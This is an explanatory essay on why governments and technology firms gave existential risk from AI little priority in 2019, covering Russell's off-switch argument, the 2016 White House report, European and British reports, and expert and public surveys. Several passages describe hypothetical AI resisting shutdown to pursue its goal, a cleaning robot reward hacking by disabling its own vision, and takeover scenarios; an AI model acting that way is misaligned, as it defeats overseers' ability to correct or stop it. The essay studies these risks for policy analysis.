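# Why governments and large technology firms gave little priority to existential risk from AI in 2019

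## What existential risk from AI meant in 2019, and what governments could have done about it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. By 2019 a small community of researchers, funders and organisations, known as the AI safety field, was working to prevent this. Governments were also working on AI, but mostly for other reasons. States from China to Tunisia had adopted AI strategies that dealt with industry, skills, data and public services, according to *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)* (weeatquince, 2022). A policy professional wrote these notes about Britain in 2019 and posted them three years later on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and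 careers to where they do the most good. weeatquince saw only "minimal action at the state level" on the dangers of far more powerful future systems.

### The terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as endurable rather than existential, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A biased hiring algorithm or a fatal self-driving car crash is even further from meeting the definition.

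Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. This definition is close to the White House's 2016 wording, quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit in the AI safety field. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition as Wikipedia gives it, is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Neither existed in 2019. Even *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), a paper on the policies that superintelligence would call for, describes superintelligence as a "speculative prospect".

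People debating AI policy in 2019 tended to sort problems by when they expected them to occur. Near-term harms came from systems already in use or close to it, and included bias, surveillance, job loss, and deepfakes (realistic but fabricated video or audio). "Long-term risks" were dangers from much more capable future systems, including existential risk. The term implied that such systems were far off, but experts disagreed widely about when they would arrive.

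### The argument for danger

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued to a general audience in 2019 that AI could pose an existential risk.

1. AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people, because they can take in more information and look further ahead.
2. Such a system pursues an objective that people give it, and the more capable the system, the more likely it is to achieve that objective.
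3. People are bad at stating what they want, so the objective will probably leave out something that matters.
4. A capable system will recognise that it cannot achieve its objective once someone switches it off, which gives it a reason to prevent that.
5. If the system is also more capable than the people who try to correct it, they fail. When enough depends on the system, the loss is permanent.

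The argument does not assume malicious developers or a malicious machine. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides from February, Russell (2019) puts the net present value of human-level AI at about $13,500 trillion, which is motive enough to build it. The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted part of a New York Times article in which Russell set aside the Hollywood plot of a robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans. His example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, so his food turned to gold too.

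Some critics replied that a machine has no reason to resist the off-switch unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with three Berkeley colleagues, answers that even a robot indifferent to its own survival must avoid "death" if death would keep it from its goal. Russell's slides summarize the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

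The 2016 paper also models a solution. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to press the switch. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, since a rational human lets the good plan run and stops the bad one. The robot does best by waiting, but only because it is unsure what the human wants. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting, and if it also thought the human might press the switch by mistake, it would expect to lose by waiting. On the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Russell advised that a machine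 should treat what people ask for only as evidence of what they want.

Nobody had turned this into a method for building advanced systems by 2019, and researchers are still working on the problem. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) starts from the same coffee example and discusses the unorthodox remedy of making shutdown the machine's primary goal.

People inside the field also raised serious objections. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) disputes the picture of advanced AI as a single rational agent with a goal. In practice, developers build many systems for many tasks, and Drexler argues that these services could together provide very general capabilities without any single mind-like agent. If this is right, the off-switch argument applies to only some designs, and people have a say in which designs they build.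 The five steps also describe how a catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is or when it would occur, so an official who accepted all five in 2019 could still fairly have asked both questions.

### What AI could do in 2019

No AI system in use in 2019 came close to the one in Russell's argument. In February 2019 the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it released in stages because it feared misuse. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word of a text. Given a short prompt, it could produce several paragraphs of fluent prose, though it often drifted off topic or contradicted itself. DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaStar, which beat a top professional at the real-time strategy video game StarCraft II. Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019) list AlphaStar among human-level milestones in *The AI Index 2019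 Annual Report*, Stanford University's yearly compilation of data on the field, but they warn that such results "say nothing about the ability of the systems to generalize to other tasks".

The AI in commercial products did narrower, more routine tasks, such as translating text, recognising images and flagging fraud. Perrault and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of large companies had adopted AI in at least one function or business unit. The number of pre-trained translation systems on the market rose from 8 in 2017 to more than 24 in 2019.

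Progress in language was harder to dismiss. Researchers launched GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, in May 2018, and by June 2019 the best systems had passed the score of non-expert humans. A harder replacement, SuperGLUE, came out in May 2019, and within five months Google's T5 model had scored 88.9, about one point below the human baseline. Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed both tests, told the AI Index that researchers were solving hard tasks about as fast as they could invent them, but had not solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". Successful models might be exploiting statistical patterns in the datasets, according to the report. On a set of grade-school science questions that simple look-up methods get wrong, the best system scored 67.7%.

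Perrault and colleagues report, from an OpenAI analysis, that the computation used in the largest training runs, in which AI systems learn from data, had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's Law, the long-standing trend in computer chips. The total increase since 2012 was over 300,000-fold, whereas the older trend would have produced a sevenfold increase. Where a developer had not published enough detail to count the operations, the analysts estimated them from the number of chips and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of capacity.

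This chart gave officials a reason to watch AI development closely. It was good evidence that developers were devoting heavy resources to ever larger systems, but much weaker evidence of what those systems would be able to do, and growth at that rate would soon become unaffordable.

### The options open to a government

Governments could have used soft law, binding regulation, or other useful measures such as research grants. Soft law means principles, guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty, though a firm that ignores a published ethics principle risks embarrassment. Binding regulation imposes legal duties that a public authority can enforce with penalties, such as revoking a firm's licence to operate if it breaches the terms.

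| Action, from cheap to drastic | What a government would do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Fund safety research | Pay universities and institutes to study how to control advanced systems | None; it is spending |
| Track progress | Measure capabilities, log failures, assess risks decades ahead | None, unless firms have a duty to report |
| Technical standards | Help engineers agree on tests and safe practice | Soft law, until a statute requires compliance |
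| Liability | Make developers pay for harm their systems cause | Binding, but it acts after the harm |
| Licensing | Require permission before a firm builds or runs certain systems | Binding, and it acts before the harm |
| Treaty or moratorium | Agree with other states to control or halt AGI research | Binding on the states that join |

People had proposed most of these well before 2019. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, review proposals going back to Bill Joy's call in 2000 for a moratorium on AGI research. Later authors proposed more money for safety research, review boards at universities, regulatory regimes for AGI, an international treaty, and global surveillance to detect rogue projects. Matthew Scherer, writing about narrow AI, thought that existing liability law and the concentration of research in large, visible companies already gave developers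 some incentive to be careful. The proposals did not form a single programme, since one author wanted AGI research stopped and another wanted the United States to speed up a "friendly" version of it.

Perry and Uuk saw another gap, as few of these writers had asked how a policy gets through a legislature. In the theory they draw on, an issue becomes a policy problem when the public finds it intolerable, government can do something about it, and people regard it as government's business. AI risk did badly on the first condition because it was remote, abstract and uncertain, which gave few groups a reason to organise around it.

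In more practical notes, weeatquince took Britain's civil nuclear safety rules and asked what the equivalent would be for AI. One administrative obstacle was that Britain's National Risk Register covered only events with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the country within five years, so a danger expected in 2040 could not appear on it, however grave. weeatquince proposed assessments that look at least 20 years ahead, with someone responsible for each risk, and a shared record of cases in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, modelled on the international reporting system for nuclear incidents.

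The main proposal was a regulator like Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation: independent of ministers, staffed by technical experts, and funded by a levy on industry if firms could bear it. Its inspectors would judge outcomes and leave the methods to the firms. They would examine a sample of projects and require advance permission only in specified extreme cases. Funding research looked cheaper. The author estimated that £3 million, or 0.1% of the British research councils' annual budget of £3 billion, could fund all existing "technical AI research" worldwide, which can only mean safety research. Perry and Uuk cite estimates of $9 million to $20 million for all spending on AI risk. On either figure, a medium-sized government could have doubled the field's resources with a negligible share of its budget.

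These notes are poor evidence of what governments heard, because weeatquince kept them private until December 2022 and by then was less enthusiastic about several of the ideas, though not about regulation. They are better evidence that someone with a working knowledge of Whitehall could assemble a detailed plan from existing institutions. In judging 2019, it also matters that weeatquince conceded that experts disagreed about the danger, and doubted that it would be sensible for a government to recognise it formally until they agreed.

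### Acting early, and the meaning of "slow"

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that affects any decision to regulate a new technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to control because few people depend on it, but nobody yet knows which effects to control for. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars in 2019 recognized both difficulties. They worried about the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to lag behind technology, but one group whose work Perry and Uuk review had found that attempts to future-proof laws tend to fail and that pre-emptive bans tend to damage a field. That group preferred soft law.

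Existential risk makes the dilemma worse. With cars or medicines, a society can wait for the first injuries before writing rules, but after an extinction it would be too late. Yet lawmakers drafting a detailed AGI law in 2019 would have had to guess at the design of machines that did not exist, and a rule written for Russell's single-minded agent might have been useless for Drexler's collection of services. Funding research and tracking progress largely avoid this problem, because they reduce uncertainty sooner without committing anyone to a particular rule. A government could therefore reasonably cite uncertainty about the technology for not passing a licensing law in 2019, but that uncertainty was a weak reason not to fund research and tracking.

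Whether governments were "slow" depends on what one compares them with. Almost any government of 2019 looks slow against the danger as people see it in 2026, but its officials could not have known what happened next. Judged against the evidence of 2019, the charge is that governments neglected something they already had good reason to take seriously, and whether that is true depends on what experts believed and what the data showed at the time. One can also compare how governments handled existential risk with how they handled other AI problems. If they passed binding rules on bias or facial recognition but left AGI alone, they treated existential risk as a special case. If they passed hardly any binding rules on AI at all, their general approach to AI explains much of their inaction on existential risk.

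## 2014 to 2018: the warnings, and the official answer that they should not drive policy

Governments had heard about existential risk from AI several years before 2019. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an account of how a machine far more capable than people might escape their control, came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. That August Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter signed by Musk, Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers. The letter called for research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, but did not call for regulation.

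In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI was a rare case in which government should regulate before the harm occurred, because a reaction would come too late. As a first step, he suggested a public body to find out what AI developers were doing. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, was surprised that anyone would want rules before knowing what they were dealing with. About a week later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live video that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called their talk "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, and a governor with no technical staff had little means of judging which of them was right.

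The federal government had given its own answer nine months earlier.

### The White House argument of October 2016

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how the United States should prepare for AI. Two of its officials, Felten and Lyons (2016), counted 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profits and companies. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published its conclusions on 12 October.

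NSTC's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covers topics ranging from drones to criminal sentencing and spends about a page on superintelligence. It fairly describes the danger that machines that design better machines might become far more capable than people. If they controlled enough critical systems, humans could end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Its argument for doing little about this has four steps.

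1. General AI (NSTC's term for AGI) will not arrive for at least decades. This is the consensus of private-sector experts, and NSTC agrees with it.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best preparation for speculative risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
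4. Long-term concerns about superintelligence therefore "should have little impact on current policy". They deserve some attention, but should not be the main driver.

The argument is better than a plain dismissal. If one course of action is best whether or not a danger is real, officials don't have to work out how likely the danger is or settle the experts' disagreement about it. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second step, but that step depends on the first, because the same policies are best in both cases only while there is time to change course later. An official who thought AGI might arrive in 2030 would have had reason to begin some things in 2016 that an official expecting it in 2080 could leave to a successor.

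The fourth step also contains two different conclusions, that the concern should not be the main driver of policy and that it should have "little impact". A concern can fall well short of being the main driver and still influence policy a good deal, as the risk of an asteroid strike influences the budget for telescopes. NSTC's reasons support the first conclusion better than the second.

### Whose consensus it was

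NSTC cited no poll of private-sector experts. In its footnote to the claim, it wrote that expert opinion on the arrival of AGI ranged "from 2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away. The covering letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years (before 2036). But sixteen pages after claiming a consensus, NSTC cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2040. If a 50% chance is spread evenly over the 24 years to 2040, purely for illustration, the chance of AGI within 20 years is about 42%, which is hard to call very unlikely.

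NSTC had grounds for discounting such surveys. The AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made. Another review found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. But this record is a reason to doubt every long-range forecast, including NSTC's own assurance about the next 20 years.

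The scientific societies that responded to the consultation gave much the same advice as the business groups, so the responses do not support the suspicion, raised by the phrase "private-sector", that companies were playing down a danger that might cost them money. OSTP published the responses, and MIRI collected extracts from those that touched on long-term safety.

| Respondent | On superintelligence | What it wanted from government |
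|---|---|---|
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers | Most AI researchers doubt the prospect that Bostrom's book describes | Money for a discipline of AI safety engineering; laws for particular uses, no blanket law |
| AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society | Decades away, and may never happen | Research on reliable systems; better public understanding |
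| US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation | Fear of rogue AI assumes that machines can become conscious | No broad regulation; research on safety and bias |
| Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank | Nobody can quantify the risk; doomsday stories belong in fiction | No alarming language from officials |
| X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company | Not discussed | No early, prescriptive rules; more technical experts in existing agencies |
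| Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford | Long-term concerns need research now | Support for four research topics, among them how to interrupt a system that has reason to resist |
| MIRI | Advanced systems may pursue a badly chosen goal all too well | Safety research; cooperation between developers; no broad regulation |

The ACM group feared that exaggerated hopes and fears would lead to disappointment and a backlash against research, as had happened to AI before, while the Chamber feared "reckless regulatory decisions". Neither society thought that AI was safe as it stood. AAAI called safety research urgent and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, citing high-speed financial trading as its example of what could go wrong.

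It is unclear how well the societies represented their members' views. AAAI had over 3,000 members, but its president and a committee wrote its response, which cited no vote or survey for what "most AI researchers" thought. In the survey that NSTC cited, most respondents expected general AI to surpass human intelligence eventually. AAAI's claim and the survey result can both be true if researchers accepted this as a distant prospect but either rejected Bostrom's account of it or did not think it worth discussing yet.

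The Chamber's objection misunderstood Russell's argument, which does not require a conscious machine. MIRI's Nate Soares made the same point in his own submission to the consultation. Other respondents set a standard of proof that an existential risk could never meet in time. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours light regulation, wanted regulators to document consumer harm before they wrote a rule.

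A few respondents wanted more from government. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told officials in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that they "must act quickly", though on jobs, education and policy. DeepMind supported a treaty to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, complained of "hysteria" about killer robots but proposed approval procedures for AI research like those for experiments on people, which comes closer to licensing than anything MIRI suggested.

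NSTC reported a general consensus among the responses that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". It gave no count, and the respondents had chosen to take part, so they were not a representative sample. Still, the summary is hard to dispute, because even MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about extinction, had recommended against broad regulation. Its reasons were that experts disagreed about the future and that AI research could do much good in the meantime. Officials who wanted to regulate AGI in 2016 would have had to go further than MIRI was asking.

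### Whether the policies really coincide

The second step of the argument is strongest for technical research. NSTC took its examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities. In one example, designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, so it learns to switch off its own vision. This "reward hacking" is a nuisance in a household robot but could be fatal in a superintelligence. X called the paper's problems the right ones for people building better products, and Bostrom's institute included reward hacking among its four topics for long-term safety, so a single research grant could serve both purposes.

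The overlap is smaller on what kind of safety work to fund. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told a White House workshop that the best protection against unintended outcomes was extensive testing, in which developers would list the bad things that could happen and write a test for each. This would have helped with one of NSTC's own examples, an image-labelling program that captioned some photographs of dark-skinned people "gorilla". MIRI's Andrew Critch was worried about systems clever enough to get around their constraints in ways nobody had listed. He wanted a theory that could predict such a system's behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for a test. To address his concern, a government would have had to fund mathematics that makers of photo software do not need.

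Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) argued strongly for more because it would speed up progress. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, said his biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it. Seeking faster progress is sensible if AI is a useful technology with manageable faults. But if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, faster progress leaves less time to find out, and a cautious government would want safety research to grow first. A research plan that the White House published alongside NSTC's report did include long-term safety, including the safety of systems that rewrite their own software, but NSTC's recommendations did not set aside any funding for it.

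The third difference was over openness. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to NSTC's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public, though he offered no evidence about their motives. He thought this underestimate led directly to weak policy. NSTC recommended open data and some transparency where federal grants paid for AI in state and local government. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and wanted the government to try to detect powerful ones, much as it monitors nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. His proposals are a direct counterexample to the second step, since they make sense only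 if the machines will be as powerful as he expected.

So the policies coincided on some of the cheaper options, such as research on reliability and tracking progress, but differed on the pace of development, disclosure, and anything like a licence or a treaty. The NSTC did not examine these cases one by one, and the organisations that might have pressed it to do so had asked mainly for research.

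### What became of the monitoring

If the government was going to wait, it needed to know when to stop. NSTC asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting closer, and they gave three kinds of answer.

- One system masters a wide range of loosely defined tasks, like a robot that does all the routine housework as well as a person.
- A single method replaces several that researchers had used for separate problems.
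- Researchers solve a specific obstacle, above all "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. A program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then need much less training to translate Chinese into French.

The NSTC recommended that its AI subcommittee, formed in May 2016, watch for such milestones and report regularly to senior officials. It also recommended that government follow progress abroad and that industry keep government informed. The recommendation to industry created no duty to report, although the NSTC warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive.

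Barack Obama described the same approach in a *Wired* interview that autumn. He said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He also thought it somewhat prudent to have benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If the signs appeared over three or five decades, he expected later generations to notice them and "figure it out". This approach assumes that the warning will be clear and early enough to act on, and that somebody in government will be watching for it.

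Obama left office in January 2017, three months after the report, but the subcommittee continued, at least formally. NITRD (2018), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, still listed it when the government invited comments in September 2018 on updating the 2016 research plan. This shows continuity in research planning, but not that anyone was telling senior officials about milestones. A lack of published reports would not prove neglect, since NSTC had asked the subcommittee only to "consider" reporting to the public.

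By 2019, a Google study of transfer learning had produced T5, a model that came within about a point of the human baseline on SuperGLUE. Its developers first trained it on a huge body of general text, then adapted it to many language tasks, using the same method for every task. This was progress on two of the three signs, though only within language. It was the kind of change that NSTC had wanted senior officials to hear about, although it did not mean that AGI was near.

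People worried about extinction still welcomed the report. In June, Conn (2016) had written in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, for the Future of Life Institute, that the federal system was "woefully unprepared" for AI. In October, MIRI called the White House report "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI reasonable. It quoted in full the passage that advises against letting superintelligence drive policy, and raised no objection. MIRI's reaction is easier to understand given that it had asked for research and got an official endorsement of research, from a government that had also discussed AGI without ridicule. This left officials with no critic among their most interested readers to ask how much money would follow, or what would happen if a milestone arrived early.

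### The European Parliament and the House of Lords

European politicians were more willing to ask for new laws, but not because of superintelligence. Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted the resolution on civil law rules for robotics that the Parliament adopted in February 2017. Her May 2016 draft warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that without preparation this could threaten humanity's control of its own destiny and even the survival of the species. The adopted text dropped the warning about survival and said only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term".

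The resolution kept part of the idea only in its preamble, which creates no policy. The body calls for humans to have control over intelligent machines at all times, but its main requests concern robots that injure people or damage property. Parliament asked the European Commission to propose liability rules, and to consider a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. Its best-known suggestion was that the most sophisticated robots might one day have a legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. None of this was binding, since only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Even so, the resolution undermines the explanation that these legislators neglected existential risk because they objected in general to regulating a young technology. They asked for binding rules where they could picture a victim and a claim for damages.

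A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, published its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The committee concentrated on the narrow AI already in use and complained that popular culture misled people by depicting AI as humanoid robots, sometimes with murderous intentions. It concluded that blanket regulation specific to AI would be inappropriate at that stage and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their own sectors needed. It also proposed five principles for a voluntary code, one of which was that AI should never be given the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. A person worried about superintelligence could support that principle, but neither it nor any of the committee's main recommendations covered a system that takes such power without being given it.

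## What experts and the public believed in 2019 about the danger and its date

Officials in 2019 had better evidence of expert opinion than the White House had offered in 2016, when it judged general AI to be decades away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018, surveyed several hundred AI researchers about when machines would outperform people and how that would turn out. The typical forecast was also decades away, but the researchers disagreed so widely, and their answers changed so much with the wording of the question, that this was a poor summary of their views.

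### What AI researchers expected

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than AGI. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

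The researchers also gave probabilities for the long-run effect of such machines on humanity. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The researchers were optimistic on balance, but 5% is high for an outcome that includes human extinction.

Half the respondents thought that the case for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves very rapidly, was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. This fits the doubts that the AAAI had reported to the White House. Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, got more support. After reading an excerpt from it, 70% agreed that it described a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% thought the problem was less valuable to work on now than other problems in the field, and only about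 8% thought it was more valuable.

The survey found that researchers took the problem seriously but that most of them would not work on it yet. Those two answers explain official behaviour better than any predicted date does. In the same survey, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research that minimises the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

Grace and colleagues worked partly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, and some of their funding came from the Future of Life Institute. A sceptical official might have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. To prevent this bias, the invitation did not mention the survey's subject. Those who replied resembled those who did not in country and, roughly, in seniority. It is harder to know whether AI researchers can forecast progress in AI at all. Grace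 and colleagues cite a long study in which political experts predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolation.

### How the wording moved the dates

Some respondents were asked about jobs instead of tasks, estimating when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 122 years, in 2138, which was 77 years later than the forecast for tasks. The two forecasts are logically inconsistent, because a job is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job.

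The researchers expected their own work to be automated especially late. Those who had studied in Europe gave a median estimate of 80 years until machines could do an AI researcher's job, and those who had studied in North America gave 124.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which the chance of having the machines would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and asked others for the chance of having them within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent forecaster would produce the same curve either way, but in a model that controlled for region and seniority, people who named a year expected the machines about 29% sooner than people who named a probability. Nobody knew which form gave better forecasts, so the team averaged them.

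Answers to the same question differed most by region. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asian universities expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with degrees from North American universities expected it in 74. An American official who relied on locally trained experts would therefore have heard a date around 2090, and a Chinese official would have heard a date in the mid-2040s.

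The 2061 estimate could still be right. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, put an almost identical question to a broader group of AI experts in 2017 and got the same median year. But people could honestly cite 2138 to justify waiting, or a 10% chance by 2025, then only six years away, to justify starting at once.

### What Americans worried about

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), published that January, was the most detailed survey of American opinion on AI. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 adults in June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Each person saw five problems from a list of 13 and scored how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each one, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very).

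All 13 problems averaged above 2. People ranked four of them highest: surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks that use AI, and the protection of personal data. Newspapers covered these subjects heavily at the time. "Critical AI systems failure", which the survey described as an accident that could kill at least a tenth of humanity, was among the problems people thought least likely. Asked separately about 15 global risks over the next ten years, respondents placed AI among the less likely and less damaging.

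Americans thought powerful AI was near. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. This is an easier standard than the one Grace and colleagues used, but the gap between the public and the experts was too large for the difference in definitions to explain. Experts had also given later dates in earlier polls. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of them in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the experts' estimates reached an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050.

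The public was also gloomier than the AI researchers. About a third expected the effect on humanity to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", with possible extinction. In 2016 the researchers had given that outcome an average probability of 9%, and had given the best outcome 27%.

Americans expected the machines sooner than experts did and liked the prospect less, but still ranked the danger low. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have expected the harm to come more than ten years ahead, or may not have regarded AI as a serious global risk. The probabilities respondents gave may also have meant little. Taken literally, they imply that about eight of the 15 global risks would occur within a decade, each harming at least a tenth of the world's people.

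The survey results gave politicians little reason to talk about extinction. Some respondents read a message quoting Stephen Hawking on AI and the destruction of civilisation, but it did not change their views on military AI or cooperation with China. Although 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management, only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies. MIT Technology Review summarised the problem in the headline *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*.

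### What researchers wanted in the autumn of 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that put similar questions to AI researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Of the 3,030 people invited, all with papers at the same two conferences, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. The results show what researchers believed in 2019, but officials could not have read them that year because they were published in 2021.

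The researchers gave their highest scores to bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles, critical system failures, data privacy and mass surveillance. System failures ranked higher than they had with the public, but the two groups saw different descriptions of them. Researchers were given the examples of a regional power cut lasting several days and a trillion-dollar market crash, while the public's version described a tenth of humanity dying. None of the researchers' 13 items mentioned extinction. The item closest to Russell's concern was making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and researchers gave it less weight than the public did.

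In the 2019 survey, 68% of researchers wanted AI safety research to have more priority, up from 47% in 2016. (The earlier paper gave 48%; the difference is due to rounding.) The rise may not reflect a shift in opinion towards the AI safety field, because the survey's definition of safety research also changed. In 2016 the examples included work on "long-term existential risks from AI systems". The 2019 examples were making algorithms understandable, making them robust to unfamiliar data, and making them do what their operators intend. A researcher who dismissed the idea of extinction from AI could support all three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may explain the rise.

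They also asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, their trust in various bodies to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and a possible international research organisation scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56. Of the bodies that researchers trusted most, only the EU could pass binding law. If a national government had wanted to take charge of AGI, many of the people whose expertise it needed would have been wary.

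The team published the forecasts from the same survey separately, in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that the team reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so its dates are hard to compare with those from the other surveys.

### The dispute over *Human Compatible*

In October 2019 Russell published *Human Compatible*, which presented his off-switch argument and his proposed remedy to general readers. He thought that highly capable machines still required several conceptual breakthroughs, and he did not claim that they were close.

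Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, was one of three researchers named that year as winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Shortly before the book appeared, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that competed for survival and rank, and a machine without that history will not want to take over unless somebody builds the drive into it.

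This argument works better against the film version of the danger than against Russell's coffee example. When LeCun and Russell debated it on Facebook that autumn, LeCun said that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they found them. Russell thought that nobody yet knew how to write the safeguards. In his book, he gave the everyday example of software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers set it to maximise clicks, and he argued that it learned to do so partly by changing what its users wanted.

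LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether developers would find flaws in time to correct them. LeCun expected developers to find them while the machines were still weak enough to fix, as engineers had with cars and aircraft. Russell feared a flaw that would appear only in a machine able to prevent the repair. No experiment in 2019 could have settled this, because nobody had such a machine.

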